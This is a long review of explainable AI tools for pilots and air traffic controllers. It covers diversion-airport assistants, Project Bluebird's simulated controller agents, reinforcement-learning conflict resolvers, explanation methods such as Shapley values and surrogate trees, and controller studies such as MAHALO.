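
The Hamburg scenario shows that a list of options may not be enough. The tool recommended up to three airports and listed the others, including Berlin. But it scored them all without considering traffic, and Berlin missed the recommended group because its weather was slightly worse. Seeing several options can help a pilot who disagrees with how a tool weighs wind against distance, but it helps less when the tool has left the same factor out of every score.

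In the NASA experiment with six aircraft, pilots mostly stopped looking at other airports when the recommended one had a low displayed risk. They are therefore least likely to compare a bad recommendation with alternatives when it looks safe, as Hanover did. The display should probably show at least one serious alternative, and why it ranked second, without pilots having to request it.

*Evaluation of an Alternate Airport Assistant Prototype*, by Paul, González Cabeza and Schmitz, reports a DLR study presented at a German aerospace congress in 2025. Fourteen pilots took part by video link in two exercises involving non-urgent malfunctions. The prototype ranked airports on five equally weighted criteria and coloured unsuitable runways red. Pilots could move the cursor over a red runway to see why the tool had excluded it, for example because of too much crosswind.

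The pilots rated most features well but liked a bar chart comparing airports less. Most called the chart very complex, and four said it was harder to interpret because each bar's height was scaled relative to the largest value. Pilots also wanted filters for medical care, aircraft maintenance and ground handling, which the prototype lacked. Paul and colleagues did not test wrong advice, and their results provide little evidence about emergencies in which pilots have only minutes to decide.

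Designers could also have the system ask the pilot to choose before it shows a recommendation. According to Zhang and colleagues, this has reduced over-reliance in experiments in other fields, but people dislike it and get no help while deciding. However, some pilots in the 2024 trial suggested it. One compared it to a captain who asks for the first officer's opinion before giving their own, so that the first officer does not simply agree. *Optimizing Decision Making in Aviation* describes a related arrangement, in which the pilot gives an assistant a goal, such as passenger comfort or profitability, and the two negotiate a new route or destination.

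### Pilot studies from 2025 and 2026

Work at DLR qualifies the NASA result on trust. *Designing for Appropriate Trust in AI-Based Pilot Assistance* (Ternus, 2026) compared two versions of the Intelligent Pilot Advisory System, one more transparent than the other. The extra transparency did not necessarily raise overall trust, but it helped pilots assess whether their trust was appropriate, which is a better aim. The finding would be more convincing with figures for how often pilots accepted good advice and rejected bad advice, but the public summary does not include them. An earlier account of the same system, *Navigating Decisions in the Cockpit* (Djartov), reports that pilots found the system helpful and liked its wider analysis of options. This is better evidence that pilots accept the system than that it is safe.

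A larger DLR study may provide better evidence. In September and October 2025, 21 commercial pilots used a cockpit simulator to test AIR-DA, a digital assistant developed by Collins Aerospace and Boeing to support decision-making during cruise. Each pilot flew three situations both with and without the assistant, according to CORDIS's *Testing a new digital assistant for pilots*, an EU research summary. The researchers recorded the pilots' decisions and eye movements, so they may be able to tell whether pilots looked at the evidence behind a suggestion or only at the suggestion. They were still analysing the data when CORDIS described the study. Neither that summary nor the announcement by DLR (2025) mentions giving the pilots wrong advice.

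## Project Bluebird and what controllers made of its agents

A controller makes many more decisions in an hour than a pilot choosing a diversion airport, and has less time for each. Project Bluebird, a UK research programme, has built software agents that control simulated air traffic and asked controllers to judge the agents' decisions and the reasons the agents display. The partners are NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. According to NATS's project description, *Project Bluebird*, more than 40 experts are involved, and the agents might one day advise controllers.

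### A software copy of London's upper airspace

The agents work in BluebirdDT, a digital twin of the high-level airspace run from the London Area Control Centre. A digital twin is a software copy of a real system that draws on that system's data. BluebirdDT uses records of over 20 million flights since 2016 (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026, *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace*). Researchers pick a sector for the agent to control. Aircraft follow their recorded tracks outside that sector and respond to the agent's clearances once they enter it.

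Controllers never know exactly how fast an aircraft will climb or how soon a pilot will react, so the twin varies both. It also gives the agent a wind forecast, but not the wind that actually moves the aircraft. Because the twin logs every state of the system, an auditor can compare the information the agent had with the actual conditions, including the wind, which investigators of a real accident would have to estimate.

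### How Hawk and Falcon choose clearances

Researchers have developed five mature agents with the twin, and controllers have mainly judged two of them, Hawk and Falcon.

Hawk follows rules that its developers drew from interviews with experts, discussions with instructors and training materials. In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) describe a decision tree with two sets of rules. The main rules keep aircraft apart, and the iterative rules are meant to shorten routes and reduce the time aircraft spend below their cruising levels. For example, when two aircraft need to pass through each other's level, Hawk can turn both so that they swap levels a safe distance apart. Hawk doesn't plan beyond the next clearance.

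*A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath et al., 2026) describes such an agent as easy to interpret and close to how controllers work. But the agent simulates only a short time ahead, so a standard manoeuvre that solves one conflict may create a worse one later.

Falcon represents each aircraft's path through the sector as a series of waypoints, with a flight level at each. Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, outline how it plans:

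1. When an aircraft enters the sector, Falcon looks for the most efficient plan for it.
2. It identifies the aircraft that are relevant to that plan, then the aircraft relevant to those, and so on.
3. It optimises the plans of the whole group together.

The optimiser, CMA-ES, generates a batch of slightly different plans, scores them, and uses the best to guide the next search. Each aircraft must leave the sector at the level and place agreed with the neighbouring sector.

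Suppose aircraft A conflicts with B, and B's best way to avoid A would bring it close to C. Hawk would resolve the conflict between A and B first, and might then have to deal with C. Falcon plans for all three at once, so it may turn A because of C, even if A and C never come near each other. That may be better controlling, but it is harder to explain on a screen.

### Who could approve or stop a clearance

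| Trial | What the agent controlled | What people did | Supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early trial with recorded traffic | London Middle sector, 20,000 to 30,000 feet | Controlled the sector above, then commented | No approval or veto |
| Exams, January and August 2025 | A fictional training sector | Instructors watched and graded | No approval or veto |
| Think-aloud study, published in November 2026 | A simulated sector | Controllers watched and commented | No approval or veto |
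| Live shadow trial, planned for 2026 | Digital copies of real aircraft | Control the real aircraft as usual | No approval or veto |
| Hypothetical trial of a learning agent | Nothing directly; it recommends clearances for real traffic | A controller accepts, changes or overrides each one | Human-in-the-loop |

Procter and Rouncefield (2026), in *Trust & Air Traffic Control*, expect agents either to control a sector under a controller's veto or to recommend clearances for approval, but they say nobody has yet specified the details. The trials so far show what controllers think of an agent while watching it, but not whether they would stop a bad clearance in time. Researchers could use the twin to test a veto, because it allows a controller to take over individual aircraft.

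In the magazine *Aerospace America*, Karp and Iannotta described the plan for the shadow trial. Live data would flow one way, out of the control centre at Swanwick, and the agent would instruct only the digital aircraft. Researchers would then compare its performance with that of the controllers on duty. As in a replay with a changed input, the comparison is weaker once the agent gives a clearance that differs from the controllers'. In January 2026 the trial was still an aim, and the project does not appear to have published any results from it.

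### Examined like trainees

The 2025 exams came from the five-month basic course at NATS's training college. Each agent controlled traffic in three 30-minute exercises that its developers had not seen. An instructor watched each run and wrote a report on safety, controlling, planning and coordination with neighbouring sectors. A certified assessor then gave the final grades.

In January, Hawk was unsatisfactory in every subject and Falcon passed only coordination. The assessor thought Hawk made short-term plans without always considering the bigger picture. Hawk's developers changed it to identify conflicts earlier and position aircraft in advance, and in August it passed every subject except safety.

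The failures in safety occurred even though neither agent let two aircraft get too close. Controllers must keep aircraft at least five nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. Trainees must also *ensure* separation, which means the aircraft will stay apart even if the controller issues no further instructions, whatever the wind does and however slowly the pilots respond. A controller can meet this standard by stopping a climb 1,000 feet below crossing traffic, but not by clearing the aircraft through that traffic's level on a prediction that the two will just miss. An instructor would fail the second climb even if an agent could truthfully explain it with "no conflict predicted".

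Some causes of poor control would not appear in any display of the traffic. In *Exploring the potential of AI*, published by CANSO, the trade body for air traffic providers, the NATS researcher Richard Cannon explains that one agent had to run with a shorter planning horizon to keep up in real time. It then sometimes planned poorly over the long term and failed. If such an agent turns an aircraft late, the reason may be a setting that someone changed before the exercise.

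Instructors don't always agree either. Carvell and colleagues had at least seven instructors independently score each of 19 runs, some by trainees and some by agents. The average rank correlation between instructors was 0.59, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. Their scores were about as consistent for agents as for trainees. That is enough agreement to make the exam useful, but one instructor's opinion of a clearance is not conclusive.

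### Controllers thinking aloud

The November 2026 study by Procter and colleagues examined explanations more directly. Controllers thought aloud while watching Hawk and Falcon work. When they selected an aircraft, coloured circles marked the surrounding traffic that limited what it could safely and efficiently do. A scrolling list showed recent clearances. Falcon's display also drew the planned paths, whereas controllers had to infer from Hawk's past clearances whether it was acting consistently with a plan. The researchers chose these features after discussions with controllers.

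In one episode, Hawk marked an aircraft called TomJet as relevant because a faster aircraft was behind it. The controllers thought this was far too cautious because "the catch up speed is 12 knots, which is basically nothing". At that speed the gap shrinks by a fifth of a nautical mile per minute, so the aircraft would reach the five-mile minimum in 25 minutes if they started ten miles apart, but in two and a half minutes if they started five and a half miles apart. The controllers could see the distance on the screen, but the study does not report it. Someone checking their verdict later would need it, along with how far ahead Hawk was looking.

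In another episode, Hawk kept giving headings to an aircraft, AKK8, that could have resumed its own route. The controllers called this over-controlling and said, "we don't understand why it's still being vectored".

The display was more useful in the first episode than in the second. The circle around TomJet showed the controllers that something was wrong and roughly why. With AKK8, they could see the fault but not its cause. Hawk might have lacked a rule for releasing the aircraft, had a rule with too strict a condition, or responded to traffic that the controllers considered harmless, and each of these needs a different repair. The controllers were asking why Hawk had not sent AKK8 back to its route, but the display did not cover excluded options.

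Falcon's displays contained more information, and controllers saw the benefit of its complete plans, but they found its behaviour harder to interpret than Hawk's. One said that Hawk immediately showed what was relevant, while Falcon also showed its plans for all the other flights, which was "a lot to interpret". Because Falcon plans for A, B and C together, a controller may have to follow three plans to understand one turn.

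Hawk's circles mark aircraft that pose a risk of lost separation, while Falcon's also mark aircraft connected through others. Relevance also depends on how the software predicts flight paths. *Graph-based Complexity Forecasts in UK En Route Airspace Using Relevant Aircraft Interactions* (2026) describes a separate filter that proved too conservative in a real sector where most aircraft were climbing or descending. The researchers improved it by estimating a range of likely climb and descent paths for each aircraft. An explanation that lists relevant aircraft should therefore state the rule used to select them.

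Mallard, a newer Bluebird agent, may make questions like the one about AKK8 easier to answer. Kent and colleagues designed it for airspace with fixed parallel lanes. It works through a ranked list of standard solutions and simulates each one, including a case with a 15-minute loss of radio contact. Every clearance stays linked to the condition that triggered it and the manoeuvre it belongs to. If Mallard also saved the solutions it tried and rejected, an investigator could see why it had not chosen them. Its evaluation so far consists only of walkthroughs with controllers and initial tests in simplified scenarios.

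Procter and colleagues call their findings preliminary and describe the sessions as formative, meaning they were intended to improve the design. They do not report how many controllers took part. They did not compare the displays with an ordinary radar screen, so controllers might have noticed AKK8 without the displays. They also did not count how many faults the controllers missed, and the controllers were not responsible for real aircraft. The episodes show that such displays can expose a fault, but not how often they do.

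### Judging reasons by professional practice

In both episodes the controllers compared Hawk with a competent colleague. The circle around TomJet was a clear explanation, but it made Hawk look worse because it revealed a poor reason. A clear explanation therefore doesn't always increase trust. One controller described becoming steadily more negative towards an agent that repeatedly failed to plan early.

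These judgements reflect the standards controllers apply in their own work. For *Trustworthy AI* (2025), Procter and Rouncefield observed work in two UK operations rooms and held discussions with 12 controllers. Once safety is assured, controllers aim for orderliness, which means giving few instructions, and for getting aircraft through the sector quickly. Keeping AKK8 on headings can be safe but still fall short of both aims.

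Controllers do not expect their tools to be perfect. One recalled a tool that flagged potential conflicts, at least half of which were never conflicts, and said the skill lay in weeding these out. Controllers may therefore be able to work with an over-cautious agent if they can learn when it is over-cautious. An explanation helps them learn this if it shows the same weakness in the same way each time.

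Professional practice is an imperfect standard. Groups of controllers who work the same shifts develop their own ways of using tools, and the exam scores show that instructors differ too. Experts can also give a developer conflicting feedback. Examiners failed Hawk for not ensuring separation, but controllers in the later study found it too cautious about TomJet. Falcon's solutions look less like the techniques taught at the college, so experts might mark down a safe and efficient route simply because it is unfamiliar.

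Even so, a supervising controller can check a familiar manoeuvre faster than a strange one and can more easily put it into standard radio phrases. When an agent does not follow normal practice, its explanation should acknowledge this and give the reason, such as a third aircraft blocking the usual climb.

The standard also depends on controllers who still control traffic themselves. UK controllers must do so for at least 14 hours a month to stay qualified. Procter and Rouncefield warn that controllers who only supervise may lose skills. They would presumably also lose some of their ability to recognise a bad reason.

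### An assurance case for explanations

Bluebird's researchers have also used an assurance case to work out what evidence they would need to show that the agents explain themselves properly. An assurance case is a structured argument that a system has a certain property, with evidence attached to each claim. Keane, Pepper and colleagues (2026) applied the method to the digital twin in *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity*.

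| Element | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal claim | States what the argument must establish | The twin is accurate and realistic enough for its intended uses |
| Context | Defines terms and limits | The uses are training and testing AI agents |
| Strategy | Groups related claims | Claims about predicted flight paths |
| Property claim | Makes a narrower claim to test | The predictor captures how descents of the Boeing 737-800 vary |
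| Evidence | Supports the claim | Simulated and real descent times differ by 31.8 seconds on one statistical measure |
| Assumption | States what the argument takes for granted | No fixed threshold marks a failure |
| Justification | Gives the reason for a choice | The standard aircraft model gives a single prediction, so it cannot be a benchmark for variation |

This layout makes gaps easy to find. The assumption shows that nobody has decided how large a difference is acceptable. A reader who saw only the figure of 31.8 seconds might take it for a good result.

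Property Claim 11 is that the agents "can explain their plans with sufficient accuracy and fidelity". Fidelity here is not the same as faithfulness. The framework defines it as how realistically the twin represents the airspace, and does not define it separately for explanations. Keane and colleagues propose several kinds of support for the claim:

- circles around the aircraft that influenced a decision
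- planned paths on the radar display, and flight strips generated from the plans
- the agent's goals, such as the agreed exit level, and the sources it used
- trade-offs, such as the components of the score that a learning agent tries to maximise
- counterfactual statements, which give the smallest change that would have led to a different decision
- logs of radar data, clearances, and measures of safety and efficiency

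Experts would judge whether the agent had circled the aircraft they consider relevant, but they could mark a faithful explanation as wrong because the decision was poor. In the TomJet episode, the controllers thought the circled aircraft was irrelevant, but if Hawk really did treat it as a threat, the circle faithfully explained its decision. An agent could also circle all the right aircraft but ignore them when choosing the turn. Replays without the circled aircraft would help detect this.

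Counterfactual statements are easier to test in this way. In the framework's example, an agent turns aircraft A right to avoid losing separation from aircraft B, and would have taken no action if B had been 1,000 feet higher, a case the twin can run. A successful test would support the claim that B mattered, but it would not explain why the agent chose a right turn instead of a left turn or a climb. Claim 11 does not require developers to list the options the agent excluded, so they could supply everything on the list and still leave that choice unexplained.

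The framework is a plan for gathering evidence. Keane and colleagues do not yet claim to have assured the twin, and they leave parts of EASA's guidance on explainability for a later, broader case. They give no test results or pass mark for Claim 11. The think-aloud study has since provided some evidence, which is favourable for the circles and mixed for Falcon's plans.

### A learning agent in a hypothetical trial

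A published case study, *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*, applies the same method to an agent that learned by trial and reward in the simulator. The scenario is a hypothetical trial with live traffic in which a controller must approve every clearance before passing it to the pilot. The case study describes the agent as having already qualified in the college exams, but this is best read as part of the scenario, since Carvell and colleagues report exams only for Hawk and Falcon, and neither passed overall.

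The agent's network has only about 8,320 parameters, but nobody can read its reasons from them. The case study lists methods of explaining it as "under investigation", including methods that estimate how much each input influenced the output. Another candidate is the agent's running estimate of future reward, which might warn a controller when it drops. But that estimate only predicts reward, and researchers would still have to find out how it relates to safety.

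The agent is rewarded for keeping to the route, maintaining separation and avoiding excessive instructions. If it recommends an unnecessarily sharp turn, the cause may be the weight that developers gave to one of these aims, which a controller could not see from the traffic on the screen. The case study therefore calls for a record of why the developers chose those weights, which traffic they used for training and which version of the agent was running. The trial team would also record every recommendation and the controller's response in real time, and update the design records throughout the trial.

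## Learned conflict-resolution tools and explanations added afterwards

Most learned tools for keeping aircraft apart use reinforcement learning, the trial-and-reward method behind the agent in Bluebird's hypothetical trial. Developers who want to explain a turn the tool recommends usually have to add a separate method after training.

### How training produces a recommendation

Developers first choose the software's state, actions and reward. The state is the set of numbers it receives about the traffic. The actions might be turns, climbs and changes of speed. The reward is a score for what happens after each action, such as a large penalty when two aircraft get too close.

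In Q-learning, a common method, a neural network estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward to expect from taking action a in state s. After each simulated step, the training program moves the estimate towards

r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and "max" takes the best action a′ available there. The number γ is slightly below 1 and makes later rewards count for less. The formula resembles the one behind ACAS X, but Q-learning bases its estimates on the outcomes of simulated flights instead of a model the designers wrote.

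After training, developers normally freeze the network. In use, it takes in a state, calculates a Q-value for each action, and recommends the one with the highest. An investigator can therefore establish that a right turn had the highest Q-value, but cannot trace that value to a requirement.

### One aircraft and one no-fly zone

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque, 2025) describes a small system for en-route control with an explanation layer. It appeared online in July 2026.

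| Part | Design |
|---|---|
| Airspace | A flat square, 40 nautical miles a side, with a circular no-fly zone of 5 miles' radius in the middle |
| Task | Guide one aircraft from the top to a target at the bottom, with no other traffic |
| State | The aircraft's position, its heading, its distance to the target, and the coordinates of the zone's centre |
| Actions | Turn 5 degrees left, keep the heading, or turn 5 degrees right |
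| Reward | Up to 200 for reaching the target, −200 for entering the zone, −50 for touching the boundary, −2 for each move away from the target |
| Network | Six inputs, two layers of 128 units, three Q-values |

If the Q-values were 141 for left, 140 for straight on and 138 for right, the aircraft would turn left. The network has about 17,800 adjustable numbers, and none of them stands for a rule such as "turn when the zone is eight miles ahead".

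Mehmeti and colleagues base the explanation on how strongly a small change in each input would affect the highest Q-value. They show the results as a bar chart, which they call a saliency map. In the one flight they present, the aircraft curves around the zone and reaches the target after 315 steps. The bars for the zone's coordinates peak between steps 150 and 200, as the aircraft passes close to it, and the distance to the target dominates after that.

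Mehmeti and colleagues describe the environment as simplified and the saliency map as preliminary. They plan to add other kinds of explanation and test more realistic traffic. They give no success rate over many flights, so the results show that the method can produce a plausible chart, but not how well the system flies.

The chart also shows only what affects the highest Q-value, while the choice of action depends on the differences between all three. If moving the aircraft a mile raised every Q-value by ten points, the aircraft's position would get a long bar even though the advice stayed the same.

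### Assumptions in the reward, the simulator and the actions

The reward falls as the aircraft misses the target by more, but it falls further for misses to the left. Leaving the grid five miles to the left of the target earns 100 points, compared with 150 for five miles to the right. The start, the zone and the target all lie on the same line, so nothing in the airspace favours either side. The imbalance probably made no difference to the flight shown, which ended at the target. In a larger system, though, a similar imbalance could train the network to favour one side, and a chart of its inputs would not show why.

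In *Diffusion-RL Based Air Traffic Conflict Detection and Resolution Method*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained an agent, Diffusion-AC, to steer one aircraft through simulated traffic of about 36 others. At each step, the agent has three options for speed (raise, lower or keep), three for flight level (raise, lower or keep) and three for heading (turn left, turn right or keep), which makes 27 combinations.

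| Design choice | What it could hide from an investigator |
|---|---|
| The agent receives data on only the three nearest aircraft | A fourth aircraft could not affect the advice, even if it was the real danger |
| The other aircraft fly straight at 800 km/h | The agent had no practice with traffic that turns or slows down |
| A step lasts about 30 seconds and allows a turn of 5 degrees at most | The agent could not have proposed an immediate turn of twenty degrees |
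| A filter removes actions that the aircraft cannot perform or that break fixed rules | A climb may be missing because of the filter, whatever its Q-value |

The reward is also an assumption. It adds 1 point for arriving and subtracts 0.5 for a loss of separation and 1 for coming within 200 metres of another aircraft. Li and colleagues also penalise delay by subtracting a small amount for every step, but they give this amount as 0.01 in one part of the paper and 0.001 in another. Over a flight of 300 steps, the total is either 3 points or 0.3, which is either three times the penalty for a near collision or less than a third of it. An auditor would need to get the correct value from the training code.

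Diffusion-AC also starts each decision from random noise, so an exact replay would need the random seed as well as the frozen network.

### Dividing the credit among the inputs

The main methods of adding an explanation answer different questions about a recommendation.

| Method | Question it can answer | Question it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | Which inputs raised the score of this turn? | Why did the turn beat the climb? |
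| Surrogate decision tree | Which simple rule usually gives the same advice? | Did the network follow that rule this time? |
| Counterfactual | Which small change would have altered the advice? | Was the advice good? |
| Reward broken into parts | Which aim made the turn beat the climb? | Which aircraft was responsible? |

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff fairly among players. Here the players are the inputs, and the payoff is the score of one action. The share of input i is

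φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

In this formula, n is the number of inputs, S is any group of inputs without input i, |S| is its size, and v(S) is the score when the model is given only the inputs in S. The last bracket is the change in the score when input i is added to S. The weights average this change over every order in which the inputs could be added.

Suppose a tool advises the twenty-degree right turn because of traffic ahead, a third aircraft on the level above, and the wind. With invented scores, the calculation might start from these figures:

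| Inputs the model knows | Score of the right turn |
|---|---|
| None | 20 |
| Traffic ahead | 50 |
| Third aircraft | 20 |
| Wind | 26 |
| Traffic ahead and third aircraft | 80 |
| Traffic ahead and wind | 56 |
| Third aircraft and wind | 26 |
| All three | 86 |

The third aircraft adds nothing by itself or after the wind, because without traffic ahead there is no need for a climb that it could block. It adds 30 when added after the traffic, with or without the wind. The weights are one third for an empty group, one sixth for each group of one, and one third for the group of two, so its share is 0 + 5 + 0 + 10 = 15. The same method gives 45 for the traffic and 6 for the wind. The three shares add up to 66, which is the rise from 20 to 86.

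These shares would be the same whether the climb scored 84 or 10. To explain why the tool recommended the turn over the climb, an engineer would have to apply the method to the difference between their scores.

A network can't normally run with an input missing, so engineers have to decide how to represent an unknown value. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, describe two common methods. One averages the network's output over values of the missing input from other cases, which can create impossible traffic, such as a jet at its cruising level with a light aircraft's speed. The other averages only over values that fit the known inputs, but it can give credit to an input the network ignores because that input tends to vary with one the network uses. Two engineers could therefore explain the same turn with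 different numbers, even if both did the arithmetic correctly.

Beechey and colleagues also criticise earlier work for mixing up an agent's behaviour, the outcomes of that behaviour and the agent's predictions of those outcomes. A Q-value is a prediction, so explaining why it was high does not explain what happened to the aircraft afterwards.

The number of groups doubles with each input, so three inputs need eight scores and twenty need more than a million. Software such as *SafeRL-Lite* (2025), which applies the formula to Q-values, therefore uses approximations. An auditor who wants to reproduce its figures needs the model, the approximation settings, and the data that stood in for missing inputs.

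### Imitating the network with a decision tree

A surrogate is a simpler model that engineers train to copy the decisions of a complex one. TAPAS, a SESAR project, used one for flow management, which delays flights on the ground so that no sector becomes overloaded. *Transparency & Explainability in higher levels of automation in the ATM domain*, by Valle, Lema and colleagues, describes a learned system in which each flight could add up to ten minutes of delay at every step. The surrogate was a decision tree that imitated these choices, and the display listed the factors that favoured a decision and those that would have favoured another.

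The staff who tried it found the explanations appropriate but sometimes hard to reach. They thought much of the detail would be more useful for training and certification than for daily work. This makes sense, since a tree describes how a system usually behaves.

The usual check on a surrogate is its agreement rate, the share of cases in which it gives the same output as the network. A high rate can mislead when most outputs are the same. If a conflict tool advises "no change" in 97 percent of cases, a decision tree that always outputs "no change" agrees 97 percent of the time but explains none of the turns. Developers should therefore report agreement separately for cases in which the network intervened. Even in those cases, the tree and the network might advise the same turn for different reasons, the tree because of the traffic and the network because of the wind.

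### Small changes and separate rewards

The Bluebird teaching case, *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*, gives a counterfactual in which the agent would not have turned an aircraft if the traffic that prompted the turn had been five miles further away. But a decision usually has more than one counterfactual. Thirty knots less wind might also have prevented the turn, and whether the display mentions wind or distance depends on how the designer chose to compare knots with miles.

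Breaking the reward into parts comes closest to explaining why one option beat another. The developers train a separate estimate for each aim and add the estimates to get the total. With invented figures, the twenty-degree turn might look like this:

| Option | Separation | Route | Instructions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn right | −2 | −5 | −1 | −8 |
| Turn left | −2 | −8 | −1 | −11 |
| Climb | −9 | −1 | −1 | −11 |

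The right turn scores higher than the left turn because the detour is shorter, and higher than the climb because it keeps the aircraft further apart. An investigator can also dispute the weights. If separation counted half as much, the climb would score −6.5 and the right turn −7, although an agent retrained with that weight might produce different estimates.

This explanation is faithful only if the agent chooses by adding up the separate estimates. If developers train those estimates afterwards to explain a network with a single output, the estimates are another surrogate.

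In *Value-Decomposed Reinforcement Learning Framework for Taxiway Routing with Hierarchical Conflict-Aware Observations*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) split the values this way for aircraft taxiing at a simulated Changsha airport, to give rare but safety-critical events enough weight in training. The separate values could also serve as an explanation if someone recorded them with each route.

### Testing an explanation

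EASA requires explanations to be valid but does not name a test for validity. In *Explainable AI*, Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026) warn that explanations added afterwards can create a false sense of understanding, and call for measures of their faithfulness and stability.

Deleting inputs is one way to measure faithfulness. In the Shapley example, removing the traffic lowers the score from 86 to 26, removing the third aircraft lowers it to 56, and removing the wind lowers it to 80. The drops of 60, 30 and 6 rank the inputs in the same order as their shares of 45, 15 and 6, so the explanation passes. The first two drops are larger than the shares because the traffic and the third aircraft have a joint effect, and deleting either one removes all of it. The explanation would have failed if deleting the top-ranked input had changed the score less than deleting one at random.

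A stability test changes the inputs by less than their normal error, for instance by moving an aircraft a tenth of a mile. If the advice stays the same but the main reason given for it changes from traffic to wind, a controller can't rely on that reason. Stability alone doesn't show that an explanation is correct, because a display that always listed the nearest aircraft as the main reason would be very stable but often wrong.

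The no-fly zone shows how a convincing explanation could fail. In the setup Mehmeti and colleagues describe, the zone is always in the middle of the grid, so the network had no examples from which to learn what a zone elsewhere would mean. It may have learned only to fly around the middle. The bars for the zone's coordinates are still long as the aircraft passes it, as a controller would expect, and the paper describes them as "heightened awareness".

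Moving the zone and running the flight again would test this. If the aircraft still made a detour around the empty centre, the chart would be misleading, and the agent would be unsafe whenever the zone was elsewhere. Mehmeti and colleagues do not report such a test. Vinuesa and colleagues object to metaphors such as a network "attending" because they can obscure what the model computes, and "awareness" has the same problem here.

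### Simple models or good results

One way to avoid these problems is to use a model that people can read directly. Vinuesa and colleagues favour models as simple as the data allow, and in science they would accept some loss of accuracy for that simplicity. In air traffic control, Mallard is the clearest example among the Bluebird agents. Kent and colleagues have built a display that replays each conflict step by step, showing the type of conflict, the solution the agent selected and the resulting changes to the plan. They intend it for training and post-session reviews, since this much detail would burden a controller during routine work.

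Li and colleagues' results only partly support the usual objection that simple models perform worse. In their densest traffic, with 48 other aircraft, Diffusion-AC came within 200 metres of another aircraft in 1.2 percent of simulated flights, compared with 3.0 percent for Safe-DQN-X, which has separate networks for safety and for reaching the goal and is meant to be easier to interpret. Three conventional learned agents did worse than both, at 5.4 to 8 percent. None of these rates would be acceptable in real traffic, though the simulator is designed to create more conflicts than a real sector would.

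Another objection is that controllers care more about whether a tool works than about its reasons. TAPAS also tested a learned conflict tool with Spanish controllers in a three-day simulation. The tool displayed the conflict and ranked the possible clearances but did not explain how the network had chosen them. Valle and colleagues concluded that controllers needed solutions that worked well more than explanations. They point out that flow managers already trust an automatic system for allocating delays because it solves the problem, even though it is a black box to them.

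In some runs, the researchers made the tool malfunction while it was acting by itself, and the controllers noticed and took over every time. That is encouraging, but these controllers still controlled traffic themselves, and they shared the worry that years of monitoring would erode their skills.

Good results are a better argument for approving a tool than clear reasons, since a tool that gives clear reasons but allows frequent conflicts is useless. But results apply only to conditions like those in the tests, and Diffusion-AC's results come from tests among aircraft that never turned. A developer can often supply some reasons as well, by having a network propose manoeuvres and ordinary, readable software check each one and record why any were rejected. The network would remain opaque, but an investigator could trace why most of the excluded options were ruled out.

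### MAHALO: explanations and personal style

MAHALO, a SESAR project that ended in 2022, examined whether a conflict-resolution tool should explain its advice or simply solve conflicts the way its user would. *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, by Westin, Borst and colleagues, reports that 34 controllers took part in Italy and Sweden and that the analysis covered 32 of them.

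Each controller first solved 36 conflicts by hand. Four to six weeks later, they supervised an agent that proposed headings, which they could accept or change. The advice came from three sources: a model of that controller's own style, a model of the group's style, and a learned model designed to find the best solution regardless of either style. The display also had three versions. The first showed only the proposed heading, the second added a diagram of safe and unsafe headings, and the third added a text explanation that included the tool's target distance between the aircraft. Every controller saw all nine combinations of advice and display in two traffic situations.

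More explanation had no significant overall effect on the controllers' responses, though acceptance tended to be slightly lower. Matching advice to a controller's style had clear effects, but they varied between situations. In one Italian situation, controllers agreed most with the "best" solution and changed its separation by 0.54 miles on average, compared with 1.62 miles for advice in their own style. In one Swedish situation, they agreed much more with the personal and group advice than with the "best" solution.

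The preferred distance between aircraft probably explains much of this. The target distance in the "best" solution was 6.6 to 7.7 miles in Italy and about 10.5 in Sweden. Westin and colleagues divided the controllers by how close their own habits were to that target. As the display explained more, the closer group's responses tended to stay the same or improve, while the other group's tended to get worse. In one situation with the text display, the typical controller in the closer group left the separation unchanged, while the typical controller in the other group changed it by 2.57 miles. Each group had only seven or nine members, and the researchers compared many measures, so the pattern needs a larger test.

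The advice was also less tailored to each controller than intended. The researchers had too little data to train a model for each controller, so they built these models by hand from patterns in six repetitions of each conflict. Most controllers had not solved a given conflict the same way every time.

An explanation that lowers acceptance of advice may still be working as intended. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, the official summary of the MAHALO project, argues that transparency should make controllers less willing to accept poor advice. MAHALO did not test this directly, because its advice varied in style but not in safety.

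An earlier project found that controllers accepted more advice when it was a disguised replay of their own past solutions. But controllers sometimes rejected their own solutions when they believed a machine had produced them, and Westin, Borst and Hilburn's *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance* examines why. Acceptance is therefore a poor measure of whether advice is good. Giving each controller a personal model would also complicate an audit, because two controllers could receive different advice about the same traffic. The record would have to identify whose model was running and which version.

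### Controller studies from 2024 to 2026

Newer studies disagree about how much explanations help. *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control* (Hurter, Degas and colleagues, 2024) tested three levels of explanation and concluded that explanations are not always necessary. *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control* (Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues, 2026) compared a solution shown alone with a heat map of good and bad flight paths, in a study of 11 experts and 10 students. The heat map reduced mental workload, measured from brain activity, and made both groups more willing to use the tool. Several researchers worked on both studies.

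The tool in that study used a genetic algorithm, which generates many solutions and keeps improving the best, rather than a learned model. The heat map showed paths the algorithm had explored, so it was partly a record of excluded options. A heat map calculated afterwards for a neural network might look the same but would be weaker evidence.

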